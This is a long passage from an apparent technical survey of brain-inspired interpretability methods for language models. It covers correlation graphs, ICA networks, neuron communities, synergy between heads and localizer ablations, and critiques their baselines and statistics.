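The density of a field's own graph also doesn't measure its overlap with other fields. In the six-article example, the graph of the true articles and the graph of the fake articles each have four nodes, three edges and a density of 0.5, but they share only one of the seven occupied cells. Measuring overlap requires comparing the cells themselves. Gomes-Jr and colleagues did this by eye in 2025, in an earlier look at the same three fields. In their graphs, artificial intelligence shared many regions with computer vision and few with digital libraries.

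### Three missing baselines

Shuffled labels are one of three comparisons that would make the bibliometric result easier to interpret. The second uses word counts in place of the activations. The user counts how often every word occurs in each abstract and puts these counts through the same reduction and grid. Word counts have no layers, but the user can reduce them seven times with different random seeds and link the seven maps.

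The third is an untrained model, with the same architecture as DistilBERT but random weights. It may seem that such a model should produce nothing but noise. It does, however, look up the same random vector every time it meets the same word. If $c_w$ is the number of times that token $w$ occurs in a document of $n$ tokens and $e_w$ is its vector, then, leaving aside positions and normalization, the average before the first layer is

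$$v = \frac{1}{n}\sum_w c_w e_w.$$

Abstracts on digital libraries and on computer vision could easily form separate clusters even in an untrained model. Random word vectors with 768 numbers are almost at right angles to each other, so documents with similar word frequencies have similar average vectors. The residual stream then carries much of this information through the random layers.

| Baseline | What the user replaces | What an equally large difference would mean |
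|---|---|---|
| Shuffled labels | The documents' real labels | The difference is no larger than chance |
| Word counts | The activations | Vocabulary alone accounts for the difference |
| Untrained model | The trained weights | The difference doesn't depend on what the model learned |

Which baseline matters most depends on the claim. If the aim is only to compare scientific fields, an untrained model doing equally well would not matter, but a good result from word counts would make the language model unnecessary. If the claim is that DistilBERT organizes information differently for each field, comparison with an untrained model is essential. Neither study reports any of the three baselines.

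### The dead salmon

A famous neuroscience experiment shows what can happen without such controls. In 2009, Craig Bennett, Michael Miller and George Wolford put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and gave it instructions to judge their emotions. A standard analysis, deliberately run without correcting for the number of voxels tested, found voxels whose signal was related to the task. If a scan has 60,000 voxels and each has a 0.1% chance of a false alarm, about 60 will pass the threshold even when there is no brain activity. The usual remedy is a stricter threshold. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the accepted error rate by the number of tests.

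*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) argues that research on neural networks has the same problem in a more serious form. The paper uses "dead salmon" to mean a case where a full analysis finds an explanation in a system known to contain no relevant mechanism. It collects earlier examples, including heat maps of important pixels that still looked plausible after researchers randomized the network's weights. Researchers using sparse autoencoders, which split activations into interpretable features, also found apparently meaningful features in untrained transformers.

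Its first demonstration closely resembles a scan with LLM-MRI. The researchers put 300 sentences from film reviews through a BERT with random weights, averaged the activations over the tokens, and reduced each layer with PCA. They tested whether each component correlated with the labels "positive" and "negative". Some correlations had p-values below 0.05, as expected from so many tests, and the paper shows them as coloured cells on a map of layers and components. The researchers deliberately did not correct for multiple testing, and they don't expect these correlations to survive the correction. A probe trained on the same activations also predicted the labels better than chance, which is harder to dismiss.

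A larger experiment compared pretrained BERT with 100 versions with random weights. The researchers trained a sentiment probe on every layer, using 1,000 sentences. The probes on all layers of the trained model did much better than guessing, but none was statistically distinguishable from those on the untrained models. BERT may still have learned something about sentiment, and its advantage over the untrained models grew in the later layers. But comparing it only with guessing would have greatly exaggerated how much of the probes' success came from training.

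Two other tests had more positive results. In the first, probes predicted each word's part of speech, such as noun or verb. Only the middle layers of BERT did significantly better than their untrained counterparts. The paper warns against concluding that the other layers lack this information. Much of it is already available from the individual words and remains after passing through random layers.

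The second test used Pythia-160m, a small decoder, to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. The researchers kept the trained word vectors and randomized only the layers above them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in location. The random layers reduced this to about 38%, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the last layers, the difference between the trained and randomized models was far too large to be due to chance. The test therefore separates what the layers add from what the word vectors already contain, which a comparison with guessing cannot do.

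The proposed remedy is to run the whole analysis on many altered versions of the model and use the p-value formula from the label-shuffling test, with altered models in place of shuffles. The smallest possible p-value is 0.048 with 20 altered models and 0.0099 with 100. For the bibliometric study, $T_{\text{obs}}$ could be the difference in density between digital libraries and artificial intelligence in DistilBERT, which the user would compare with the same difference in 100 untrained copies.

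The paper also suggests milder alterations, such as randomizing a single block, using a partly trained model, or rotating the activations in a random direction. These test different things, and rotation would be useless for most NRAGs because it leaves all distances between documents unchanged. PCA would give the same map, apart from possible reflections, and UMAP with ordinary distances would start from the same neighbours.

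Better statistics do not solve every problem that the paper describes. One is a mismatch between what is measured and what is claimed, as when researchers treat a probe's ability to read a concept as evidence that the network computes it. The deepest problem, according to the paper, is non-identifiability, where several incompatible explanations fit the evidence equally well. In its example, a network copies an input of 0 or 1 to two units, *A* and *B*, and outputs 1 if either unit is 1. Removing *B* shows that *A* alone reproduces the behaviour, and removing *A* shows the same for *B*. More data of this kind can't distinguish the two explanations. Forcing each unit to 1 in turn while the input is 0 shows that both affect the output.

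These demands do not apply to exploratory work, which suggests hypotheses rather than testing them. This exempts much of the 2024 proposal by Costa and colleagues, who offered LLM-MRI as a way to explore questions about a corpus. The demands do apply to the bibliometric study, which concludes that its results prove the pattern of activation in a language model is not random but related to the subject of the text. Running the same 1,500 abstracts through models with random weights would show how much of that pattern depends on training.

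## Networks of neurons that are active together

A region in an NRAG is a set of documents, so a researcher cannot switch it off to see what it does. Other researchers have instead analysed the model's own neurons, following them from token to token. A 500-token article gives each neuron a series of 500 values, much as a brain scan gives each voxel a series of readings. Neuroscientists analyse such series in two main ways, and both now have counterparts for language models. In a task design, they look for voxels whose signal follows the timing of a task. In a resting design, they look for voxels whose signals rise and fall together while the person does nothing in particular.

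### A task in blocks

Nencka, Muftuler and colleagues (2023), in *On Functional Activations in Deep Neural Networks*, made an early attempt at the task design with Galactica-125M, a small model that Meta trained on scientific text. Each experiment alternated eleven "off" blocks, with prompts on assorted topics, and ten "on" blocks about one field, such as paleontology or pathology. A block consisted of one prompt, from which the model generated up to ten tokens. The researchers saved 259,744 values from the model's layers for every generated token and fitted a linear model to each series:

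$$y(t) = \beta_0 + \beta_1 b(t) + \varepsilon(t),$$

where $b(t)$ is 1 during the "on" blocks and 0 otherwise, and $\varepsilon(t)$ is the remaining noise. A value counted as active if $\beta_1$ passed a threshold of 0.0001 after a Bonferroni correction.

They ran each experiment five times with new prompts. The active values overlapped much more between two runs on the same field than between different fields. The two medical fields, pathology and medical imaging, overlapped the most with each other. They then set one run aside and defined a field's network as the values active in at least three of the other four. In the set-aside run, the network with the largest share of active members matched the field of the prompts in all five cases. Two controls, one with random topics and one with strings of random words, produced no consistently active values.

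The repeated runs are better evidence than the p-values, because the ten tokens of a block all come from one prompt and are not independent observations. The runs show that some values respond reliably to prompts about a field. Those values could still be responding to single words, since prompts about paleontology tend to mention fossils. To reduce this risk, the researchers asked GPT-4, which wrote the prompts, to use no word more than ten times per list. They proposed shrinking a model by removing everything outside a network, but did not try removing anything.

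### Predicting perplexity from correlations

Graph probing, the method of *Probing Neural Topology of Large Language Models*, is closer to a resting design. The model reads a text, and the researchers record the hidden-state neurons of one layer at every token. If $h_{it}$ is the value of neuron $i$ at token $t$ and $\bar h_i$ is its average over the text, the edge between neurons $i$ and $j$ is their Pearson correlation:

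$$r_{ij} = \frac{\sum_t (h_{it}-\bar h_i)(h_{jt}-\bar h_j)}{\sqrt{\sum_t (h_{it}-\bar h_i)^2}\,\sqrt{\sum_t (h_{jt}-\bar h_j)^2}}.$$

For GPT-2, each text gives a 768 × 768 table of correlations. The latest version of the paper, from January 2026, uses between 10,000 and 12,000 web texts per model, each 256 to 1,024 tokens long.

A probe then has to predict from this table how well the model predicted the text. The measure is perplexity,

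$$\text{PPL} = \exp\!\left(-\frac{1}{n}\sum_{t=1}^{n}\log p(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. If that probability is always 1/20, the perplexity is 20, as if the model were choosing among 20 equally likely tokens. Lower is better.

The simplest probe multiplies each correlation by a weight and adds the results. A second probe is a small neural network with one hidden layer. The researchers also built a graph neural network, which passes information along the edges and needs far fewer weights. They trained on 80% of the texts and tested on the rest. The scores below are $R^2$, the share of the variation in perplexity across the test texts that the predictions explain. Always predicting the average perplexity would score 0.

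| Model | Averaged activations, linear | Averaged activations, small network | Correlations, linear | Correlations, small network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.85 | 0.91 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.42 | 0.43 | 0.86 | 0.89 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.86 | 0.91 |

Removing the weakest 90% of the edges hardly changed the predictions. With only the strongest 1% of edges, $R^2$ was still above 0.6. Sparse graphs also worked for models with up to 14 billion weights. In the small models, the middle layers gave the best predictions.

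The comparison supports the claim that the graph contains richer information about performance than each neuron's average activation does. It doesn't support the researchers' broader conclusion that the graph contains much richer information than the activations themselves. Every correlation is calculated from the activations, so the graph cannot contain any information that a full recording lacks. Someone with the last layer's hidden states, the output weights and the text could calculate the perplexity exactly, because the model computes its probabilities from those states and weights. The activation probe did worse because it received only one average per neuron, or 768 numbers for GPT-2, while the graph probe received 589,824. Averages discard all variation within a text, while correlations keep some of it. A fairer comparison would also give the activation probe each neuron's standard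 deviation, or several hundred thousand other summaries of the same recording.

The correlations also don't depend on the order of the 500 tokens' vectors, so the graph shows which neurons tend to have high activations at the same tokens but not how activity develops through the text.

The probe may be detecting a property of the text more than the model's skill. A list that keeps repeating the same words is easy to predict, and its vectors keep returning to the same few points, which affects the correlations. A result from an earlier version of the paper fits this explanation. The researchers followed Pythia-160M through its training and could already predict perplexity to a meaningful degree after eight training steps. Average perplexity was then about 43,000, little better than guessing among the roughly 50,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary. A relationship that appears before almost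 all learning is weak evidence about what the model has learned, for the same reason that a probe's success on an untrained model is. The researchers instead suggest that models first form an informative structure and then build their language ability on it.

The same researchers found that graphs of the same text from different models resemble each other. They trained two encoders to match GPT-2's graphs with Qwen2.5's. The graph of the same text ranked above the graph of a different text about 91% of the time. They regard this as a sign of shared organization, but the graphs may also match because they come from the same text. A baseline of simple text statistics, such as the share of repeated words, would help distinguish these explanations.

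The graph's advantage was smaller when the target was a fact about the content. With the small-network probe on GPT-2, $R^2$ rose from 0.34 to 0.54 for the release year of artworks and from 0.57 to 0.65 for the location of places.

### Are the hubs only dominant coordinates?

Some neurons correlate strongly with many others. The researchers call these neurons hubs and found about 40 stable ones. They also found a "default network" of connections that persists across exam questions on different subjects. The idea comes from neuroscience, where researchers have found a core pattern of connectivity in the human brain that largely persists across tasks.

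A few extreme values could produce such hubs. Suppose two neurons vary independently with a standard deviation of 1 but both jump to 50 at the first token, as happens with massive activations. In a text of $n$ tokens, their correlation is about

$$\frac{50^2}{50^2+n},$$

or 0.91 for 256 tokens and 0.71 for 1,024, although they have nothing in common at any other token. Every neuron with a large first value would be strongly connected to every other such neuron. Leaving out the first token, or correlating ranks instead of values, would show how many hubs survive.

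The intervention experiments partly address this. The researchers set the top 1% of neurons to zero, choosing them by their number of strong connections, by the size of their activations, or at random. They tested five sizes of Qwen2.5 on MMLU, a benchmark of exam questions, and also tested LLaVA, a model that processes images as well as text. When LLaVA had to count objects in pictures, zeroing either targeted set left accuracy far lower than zeroing random neurons did, and zeroing the most connected neurons did the most damage. The number of strong connections was therefore a somewhat better guide to important neurons than activation size. But the most connected neurons can overlap with those that have the largest activations, and zeroing a massive activation is known to be much more harmful than replacing it with its average. Replacing the most connected neurons' activations with their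 averages would better test whether the model uses the way those activations vary from text to text.

The researchers also pinned single neurons of Qwen2.5-0.5B to fixed values and compared the effects on different subjects. Pinning neuron 894 in layer 12 changed 3.57 times as many answers to science and engineering questions as to social science questions. The researchers call it a "STEM neuron" but describe the finding as preliminary. A neuron chosen from many for its high ratio will usually have a lower ratio on new questions.

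### Independent component analysis

Correlations connect pairs, but neuroscientists often want whole networks. Their standard tool for this is independent component analysis (ICA). The textbook example is a room with two speakers and two microphones. Each microphone records a mixture of both voices, and ICA recovers the voices without knowing how they were mixed. Applied to a language model, it treats the value of neuron $j$ at token $t$ as a mixture of hidden sources:

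$$x_j(t) = \sum_k a_{jk}\, s_k(t).$$

The weight $a_{jk}$ is how strongly source $k$ affects neuron $j$. The neurons with large weights for one source form a network.

ICA needs more than correlations to do this. Suppose two sources are coin flips worth 1 or −1, and two neurons carry their sum and their difference. The neurons are uncorrelated, and PCA finds no direction with more variance than any other. But they aren't independent, because whenever the sum is 2 or −2, the difference must be 0. ICA uses such dependence. Mixtures of independent signals tend to look more like a bell curve than the signals themselves, so ICA searches for directions in which the data look least like a bell curve.

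The common algorithm, FastICA, first rescales the data to vectors $z$ whose coordinates are uncorrelated and have a variance of 1. It then starts from a random direction $w$ and repeats the step

$$w \leftarrow \mathbb{E}\big[z\, g(w^\top z)\big] - \mathbb{E}\big[g'(w^\top z)\big]\, w,$$

where $g$ is a curved function such as tanh. After each step it scales $w$ back to length 1, and it stops when $w$ no longer changes. Further sources must lie at right angles to those already found. The user chooses how many sources to look for, and the algorithm will return ten networks from any suitable recording if asked for ten. Getting ten networks is therefore not a discovery, but finding the same ones in new data may be.

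*Brain-Inspired Exploration of Functional Networks and Key Neurons in Large Language Models* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2025) applied this to GPT-2, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and ChatGLM3-6B. Its "neurons" are the outputs of the feed-forward layers, so GPT-2 has 12 × 768 = 9,216 neurons. The researchers combined recordings of news, encyclopedia articles, mathematics problems and computer code into ten template networks. They then analysed further texts one at a time and counted the networks in each that resembled a template. Two networks counted as similar if they shared more than 20% of their combined neurons, which for two networks of 30 neurons each means more than ten in common.

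GPT-2 had 2,716 such matches in total across all templates and kinds of text, compared with 648 for Qwen and 19 for ChatGLM. One Qwen template appeared in all four kinds of text, and another only in code. Liu and colleagues suggest that the larger models do have stable networks but divide their functions more finely, so that ten components from a short text are too few. They may be right, but the counts fit equally well with the larger models lacking stable networks. Deciding between these explanations would require longer texts and more components.

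### Masking the components

In the more important part of the study, Liu and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-2 for several tasks and then masked, or switched off, the neurons in all ten networks, which made up less than 2% of the total. For comparison, they masked a random 15% of neurons.

| Task | Intact | 15% at random | Ten networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| News topics (AG News) | 0.861 | 0.849 | 0.556 |
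| Sentiment (SST-2) | 0.916 | 0.908 | 0.544 |
| Paraphrases (MRPC) | 0.794 | 0.794 | 0.738 |
| Question answering (SQuAD) | 0.340 | 0.315 | 0.134 |

The scores are accuracies, except for SQuAD's F1, which measures overlap with the correct answer. On the sentiment task, GPT-2 did little better than chance after the networks were removed. The effect of removing a single network varied greatly. On news topics, removing one network of 36 neurons reduced accuracy to 0.575, while removing another of 37 neurons left it at 0.854.

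The random comparison removed at least seven times as many neurons, so the number of missing neurons cannot explain the damage, but their variance might. FastICA's sources have a variance of 1, so a neuron's squared weights add up to its variance, or to the part of it that the chosen sources account for. If one threshold applies to all neurons, the most variable ones will pass it most easily, whatever their function. The sizes of the networks also suggest this. The ten networks for news topics have 366 members between them, but 2% of the 9,216 neurons is only 184, so many neurons must belong to several networks. A control that masked an equal number of the most variable neurons would show whether ICA adds anything to choosing by variance.

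Masking damaged the larger models too broadly to show what a network does. Qwen and ChatGLM received their tasks as prompts without fine-tuning, and after masking, many of their scores fell to exactly zero. Random guessing gets about half the answers right on a task with two possible answers, so a score of zero means that the model no longer produced usable answers. Liu and colleagues confirm that masking had severely compromised the models' ability to write coherent text.

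They also did the reverse, masking all neurons except those in the networks. Performance generally recovered as ICA extracted more networks. Liu and colleagues conclude that about 10% of the neurons are enough for acceptable performance. GPT-2 needed 865 neurons (9%) to match the intact model's score on identifying duplicate questions, but 2,109 (23%) on judging whether sentences are grammatical. On the grammar task, however, extracting 512 networks instead of 256 gave fewer neurons and a lower score.

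### Communities of modules and neurons

Community detection also looks for groups, but it starts from a graph, so the result depends heavily on what the edges are.

Bhandari, Chen and Gao (2025), in *Unraveling the cognitive patterns of Large Language Models through module communities*, studied larger units, the modules of Llama 2 and two of its variants, Llama-Chat and Vicuna. They linked cognitive skills to the datasets that require them, and linked datasets to the modules that pruning suggested were important for them. They then left out the datasets in between to get a graph of skills and a graph of modules. Two modules have a strong link if they matter for the same skills, whether or not they are active at the same time.

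The skills formed communities that did not match standard categories such as memory, executive function and language. The modules also formed communities, each with its own mixture of skills. Bhandari and colleagues then fine-tuned only the community associated with a set of skills. This changed the weights more than fine-tuning an equal number of random modules, but gave no clear advantage in accuracy, and fine-tuning all modules worked best.

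Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026), in *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, put the causal question into the graph itself. They worked with Llama-3.1-8B and the neurons inside its feed-forward layers. For each of ten million prompts, they estimated how much each neuron influenced the prediction:

$$a_j = \left| h_j\, \frac{\partial \log p(\hat y)}{\partial h_j} \right|,$$

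where $h_j$ is the neuron's activation and $\hat y$ the most likely next token. The derivative measures how much the prediction would change if the activation changed slightly. A neuron that is very active but has no effect on the prediction scores zero, although it could be a hub in a correlation graph.

The researchers kept the five most influential neurons per layer for each prompt and connected neurons that were often influential together. Neurons that are influential in many prompts will often overlap by chance, so the edges measure how far the number of shared prompts exceeds the number expected by chance. For example, if two neurons are each influential in 10,000 of the ten million prompts, they would share about 10 prompts by chance, with a standard deviation of about 3.2. If they share 36, they are more than eight standard deviations above chance, which is enough for an edge. The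 researchers also removed 17 "always on" neurons that were influential in over 20% of prompts. Together, these steps keep the communities from depending on a few dominant neurons.

They then tested the communities on another ten million prompts. They compared next-token probabilities before and after an ablation by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence,

$$D(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_x p(x)\log\frac{p(x)}{q(x)},$$

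which is 0 if nothing changed. A community had to pass in both directions. Removing it had to change the prediction by at least 0.7, and keeping it while removing the other feed-forward neurons in the same layers had to change the prediction by at most 0.2. Removing those layers' feed-forward neurons altogether, apart from the always-on ones, also had to do damage, since otherwise keeping the community would prove nothing.

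One community consists of six neurons in six layers that promote words beginning with a vowel after "an". After "Diagnostic services play an", the model's top prediction was "essential", but without the six neurons it was "crucial". On 8,000 prompts ending in "an", removing the six gave a median divergence of 4.99, while removing six random neurons changed very little. Keeping only these six and four always-on neurons, out of 86,016 in the six layers, gave a median divergence of 0.053. The six neurons can therefore stand in for what the feed-forward neurons of their layers contribute to this prediction, but they do not produce the sentence by themselves, because the attention heads and the other 26 layers were intact throughout.

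Other communities determine whether "is" or "are" follows "there", add numbers, or complete fixed phrases such as "each other". In all, 10.3% of the new prompts had at least one layer whose contribution a community could explain, and 3.3% had at least twelve such layers. Shilov and colleagues do not determine whether the remaining prompts involve more widely distributed computations or communities that their method missed.

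### Synergy between attention heads

Correlation cannot detect information that two units carry only in combination. Partial information decomposition is meant to separate this case. It divides the information that two sources $X_1$ and $X_2$ provide about a target $Y$ into four parts:

$$I(Y;X_1,X_2) = \text{Red} + \text{Unq}_1 + \text{Unq}_2 + \text{Syn}.$$

Redundant information is available from either source, unique information from only one, and synergistic information only from both together. Suppose $X_1$ and $X_2$ are coin flips, and $Y$ is 1 if they differ and 0 if they match. Neither flip alone gives any information about $Y$, but together they determine it, so the whole bit is synergistic. If both sources are instead copies of $Y$, the whole bit is redundant.

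In *A Brain-like Synergistic Core in LLMs Drives Behaviour and Learning*, Urbina-Rodriguez, Fountas and colleagues (2026) applied an extension of this method to attention heads. They gave models prompts from six categories, from grammar correction to creative writing, and recorded the length of each head's output vector for each of 100 generated tokens. For every pair of heads, they measured the synergy and redundancy that persist from one token to the next. Unlike the correlations in graph probing, these measures depend on the order of the tokens. They then ranked the heads from most synergistic to most redundant.

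Synergy dominated in the middle layers of Gemma 3, Llama 3 and Qwen 3, while redundancy dominated in the early and late layers. DeepSeek V2 Lite showed the same pattern between its experts, the feed-forward parts of which it uses only a few for each token. In Pythia-1B, the pattern was absent at the start of training and developed gradually, so the architecture alone does not produce it.

The method measures the length of each head's output vector but not its direction, a simplification that Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge. It also analyzes heads in pairs, so it cannot detect information that exists only in a combination of three. *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition* (2026), which presents the result as a model for such research, explains that the method uses pairs because a full decomposition over all units is intractable.

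The amounts also depend on how one defines redundancy, because the standard quantities give three equations for four unknowns. For each outcome, the study uses the smaller of the two sources' contributions. If $Y$ lists the results of two coin flips, this definition gives one bit of redundancy and one of synergy, even though the flips are independent.

Switching off heads in order of synergy changed the models' predictions faster than switching them off in random order. Adding noise to the most synergistic 25% of heads reduced accuracy on MATH, a set of competition problems, more than adding it to random or redundant heads. The researchers also trained only half of the heads of Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B by reinforcement learning. Training the synergistic half gave results about 1.4 standard deviations (across runs) better than training a random half, and about 5 better than training the redundant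 half. With supervised training on worked solutions, the results did not differ significantly.

These experiments show that the ranking identifies heads that matter, but not that they matter because of synergy. The synergistic heads are mostly in the middle layers, while the random heads come from the whole model, and damaging any heads in the middle layers might have similar effects. Choosing the random heads from the same layers, with the same number in each, would separate the effect of synergy from the effect of depth.

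### What correlation establishes without intervention

If a correlation between two neurons holds on new texts of the same kind, one neuron's value helps to estimate the other's. This is enough to find duplicate neurons, compress a recording or choose candidates for an experiment.

Correlated activity between two neurons is weak evidence that one influences the other. While a transformer reads a given text, the hidden states of a layer depend only on the layers below, so no hidden-state neuron can affect another in the same layer, at the same token or a later one. The edges in graph probing all connect neurons in the same layer, so each correlation must come from shared causes in earlier layers or from the text itself.

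Correlation also doesn't show which neurons the model uses. Suppose neurons *A* and *B* both copy the same signal, but later layers read only *A*. The two neurons correlate perfectly with each other and equally with the output, yet only switching off *A* changes the output. Measuring correlations over more texts would not reveal this difference as long as both neurons keep copying the signal.

Two variables can be uncorrelated and still be dependent. If *B* equals *A* with its sign flipped in a random half of the cases, their correlation is zero, even though *A* determines the exact magnitude of *B*.

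Interventions can also mislead if they are too small. Shilov and colleagues found that the six "an" neurons are mostly redundant. Removing any one of them did almost no damage, so an experiment that ablated neurons one at a time would have missed all six.

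## Finding task-selective units and testing them by damage

Researchers can start from a skill and look for the neurons that respond to it, rather than grouping neurons first and then asking what each group does. Neuroscientists do this with a localizer, which compares responses to two kinds of input and picks out the units that respond more to one of them. The best-known localizer finds the human language network, a set of areas mostly in the left frontal and temporal lobes. These areas vary in exact position from person to person, so in 2010 Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues proposed locating them separately in each participant.

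A person in the scanner reads sentences and lists of pronounceable non-words. Both involve looking at letters and sounding them out, but only the sentences have grammar and meaning. The voxels that respond more to the sentences make up that person's language network. These voxels respond much less to arithmetic or music. People with brain damage only in these areas can lose much of their language but largely keep the ability to calculate, reason and work out what others believe.

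### The localizer in a language model

*The LLM Language Network* (AlKhamissi, Tuckute and colleagues, 2025) applied the same method to language models. Each model processes 240 sentences of 12 words and 240 lists of 12 non-words, all taken from the brain experiments. The software cuts each text to at most 12 tokens and records the last token's hidden state after each block. A Llama 3 model with 32 blocks and 4,096 numbers per hidden state has 32 × 4,096 = 131,072 hidden-state neurons to test.

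For each neuron $j$, a Welch's t-test compares the two conditions:

$$t_j = \frac{\bar a_j^{S}-\bar a_j^{N}}{\sqrt{\dfrac{(s_j^{S})^2}{240}+\dfrac{(s_j^{N})^2}{240}}},$$

where $\bar a_j^{S}$ and $\bar a_j^{N}$ are the neuron's average activations for sentences and non-words, and $s_j^{S}$ and $s_j^{N}$ are the standard deviations. If both standard deviations are 1 and the averages differ by 0.5, $t$ is about 5.5. Because the formula divides by the spread, a neuron doesn't get a high score just for having large values.

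The neurons with the highest $t$ are called the model's "language units". In the Llama model, the top 1% comprises 1,310 neurons. The researchers ablate these neurons, run the model on language tests, and compare the results with those from ablating an equal number of neurons drawn at random from the rest. They repeat the random draw three times.

Two details affect what the selected neurons represent. Tokenizers break non-words into more pieces than ordinary words, so 12 tokens may cover most of a sentence but only four or five non-words. Some neurons could therefore be selected because they distinguish whole words from fragments, regardless of grammar. Hidden states also include what earlier blocks added, so the selectivity of a neuron selected after block 20 may come from block 5, and ablating that neuron removes what every block up to that point contributed to its value.

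### Damage to the language units

AlKhamissi and colleagues tested ten models on three benchmarks. SyntaxGym has 30 sets of grammar tests. BLiMP has 67 sets of 1,000 sentence pairs, and a model gets a pair right if it gives the acceptable sentence a higher probability than the unacceptable one, so guessing scores 50%. GLUE has eight broader tasks, such as judging a sentence's sentiment. The table gives the average of the three scores for six of the models.

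| Model | Intact | Top 0.125% ablated | Top 1% ablated | Random 1% ablated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT2-XL | 71.0 | 68.9 | 58.0 | 68.8 |
| Gemma-2B | 69.7 | 45.4 | 38.2 | 60.3 |
| Phi-3.5-Mini-Instruct | 77.7 | 54.9 | 41.0 | 76.0 |
| Llama-2-13B | 75.8 | 69.3 | 36.9 | 72.9 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 77.1 | 75.4 | 55.9 | 76.1 |
| Falcon-7B | 69.6 | 65.0 | 42.1 | 69.1 |

Ablating the top 1% lowers the average over all ten models from 73.3 to 44.8, while random ablation lowers it only to 70.9. On BLiMP, Gemma-2B and Llama-2-13B drop to between 51% and 52%, hardly better than guessing. In Gemma-2B, ablating just 46 neurons lowers the average by 24 points.

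On a separate set of stimuli, the language units still responded most to sentences, less to scrambled words and to sentences with invented content words, and least to scrambled non-words. The human language network's responses follow the same order. The units also responded less to equations, C++ code and random characters than to sentences. Randomly chosen neurons showed a different pattern.

The ablation results show that the selected neurons matter far more than typical ones, but they are weaker evidence that the neurons are specialized for language. Given the words "The quick brown fox", Mistral-7B without its language units repeated the word "fool", while the randomly damaged model continued with the lazy dog. A model that can't continue a familiar phrase will fail any test that requires it to read, as AlKhamissi and colleagues acknowledge. In people, reasoning can survive the loss of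 language, but a text model that loses language can't understand a question on any subject.

Testing the damaged models on equations and code, to which the language units respond less, could get around this problem. If a model without those units could still complete "12 + 7 =" but not an English sentence, the case for specialization would be much stronger. The GLUE results hint at something similar, since the damage lowered performance more on judging grammar and sentiment than on two tasks that ask whether one sentence answers or follows from another. But those two tasks would also show only a small drop if the model was already close to guessing on them before the damage.

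The random controls have the same weakness as those for the synergistic heads, because they come from the whole model while the language units cluster in certain layers. Random draws can also include vital units. In Gemma-2B, removing a random 0.5% of units lowered performance by less than one point, but removing a random 1% lowered it by more than nine, perhaps because one of the three draws included a coordinate on which the whole model depends. A few such coordinates among the language units could account for much of the effect of removing those units, so it would help to see the results with the largest coordinates left out.

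### Reasoning and theory of mind

The same researchers tried two more localizers. The multiple demand network is a set of brain areas that respond to almost any difficult task. To find its counterpart in the models, they contrasted 100 hard sums, using numbers from 100 to 200, with 100 easy ones. The theory-of-mind network responds when people think about what others believe. Its localizer compares ten stories about a person with a false belief to ten about an outdated photograph or record. This time, all ten models were instruction-tuned, meaning trained to follow instructions.

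Ablating the top 1% of units lowered the average score on multiple-choice questions from MATH from 37.5% to 34.3%, while random ablation lowered it to 35.7%. On ToMi, a set of short stories with questions about where a character will look for an object, the score fell from 64.9% to 60.0% after targeted ablation and to 60.1% after random ablation. Targeted ablation was barely more damaging than random ablation for mathematics, and no more damaging for theory of mind.

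Individual models varied widely. Phi-3.5-Mini lost eight points on MATH when its selected units were missing and none with random damage. Qwen2.5-3B lost nine points in both cases. In the detailed results for Phi-3.5-Mini, accuracy fell by 14 points on the easiest questions and by less than five on the hardest, although AlKhamissi and colleagues expected larger drops on harder questions and name it as one of three models with that pattern. However, guessing among four answers scores 25%, and the intact model got only 32% of the hardest questions right, so its accuracy on them could fall only seven points before reaching chance.

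A change in score may also have little to do with the skill being tested. On ToMi, a theory-of-mind test, Phi-3.5-Mini's accuracy on false-belief questions fell from 51% to 18% after both targeted and random damage. Its accuracy on true-belief questions rose from 86% to over 96% in both cases. Guessing between two possible answers should give about 50%, so 18% means that the model was systematically choosing the wrong one. A model that always named the object's present location would show this pattern, because that answer is right only when the character saw the object move.

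*Evaluating Contrast Localizer for Identifying Causal Units in Social & Mathematical Tasks* (Jamaa, AlKhamissi and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up by some of the same researchers, gave a clearer negative result. They tested 11 language models and five models that also process images, with 3 to 90 billion weights. They set the top 1% of units to zero, then did the same with the least active 1% and with 15 random draws, and compared the damage. On six benchmarks, removing the top units did not cause significantly more damage than removing the controls. On MATH, removing the least active units was significantly worse than removing either the top units or random ones.

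That finding is less odd given that a low activation in a hidden state can be a large negative number, which later layers can use as readily as a positive one. Jamaa and colleagues suspect that the stimuli were too narrow, because addition and subtraction cover little of mathematics, and that block outputs may be the wrong place to look for reasoning.

### Choosing on one half and checking on the other

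A localizer always returns as many units as the user asks for, even if the two conditions do not differ. If each condition had ten stories and the data were pure noise, the top 1% of neurons (about 1,310 in the Llama model) would all have a $t$ above about 2.55, and each would look significant on its own.

Neuroscientists guard against this by choosing units with one half of the stimuli and measuring those units' selectivity with the other half. Units chosen because of noise will, on average, show no difference on the second half. Even units with a real difference will usually show a smaller one, because the selection favours units whose difference was inflated by chance on the first half.

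How much smaller depends on the number of stimuli. Suppose a neuron's activations have a standard deviation of 1 in each condition, and the true differences between conditions vary across neurons with variance $\tau^2$ around zero. With $n$ stimuli per condition in each half, the noise in a measured difference has variance $2/n$. If both are normally distributed, the share of the measured difference that survives on the second half is, on average,

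$$\frac{\tau^2}{\tau^2+2/n}.$$

If $\tau = 0.2$, about 71% of the difference survives with half of the language localizer, which has 120 sentences and 120 lists. Only 9% survives with half of the theory-of-mind localizer, which has five stories of each kind. The same ten pairs of stories are enough to find the network in a human brain, but each voxel averages over hundreds of thousands of cells, and neuroscientists know roughly where to look. The small number of stories is a plausible reason for the poor results in language models, and writing several hundred more would be an easy way to test this.

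A second check is to choose $k$ units separately on each half, giving sets $A$ and $B$, and compute their overlap, $|A\cap B|/k$. Two random sets of 1% would share 1% of their members, or about 13 of 1,310. This baseline is higher if the selected units are concentrated in a few layers. If they all lie in four layers of 4,096 neurons each, two random choices within those layers would share 8%. AlKhamissi and colleagues showed that the language units respond similarly to new stimuli, but they don't report how many of the same units would be chosen using them.

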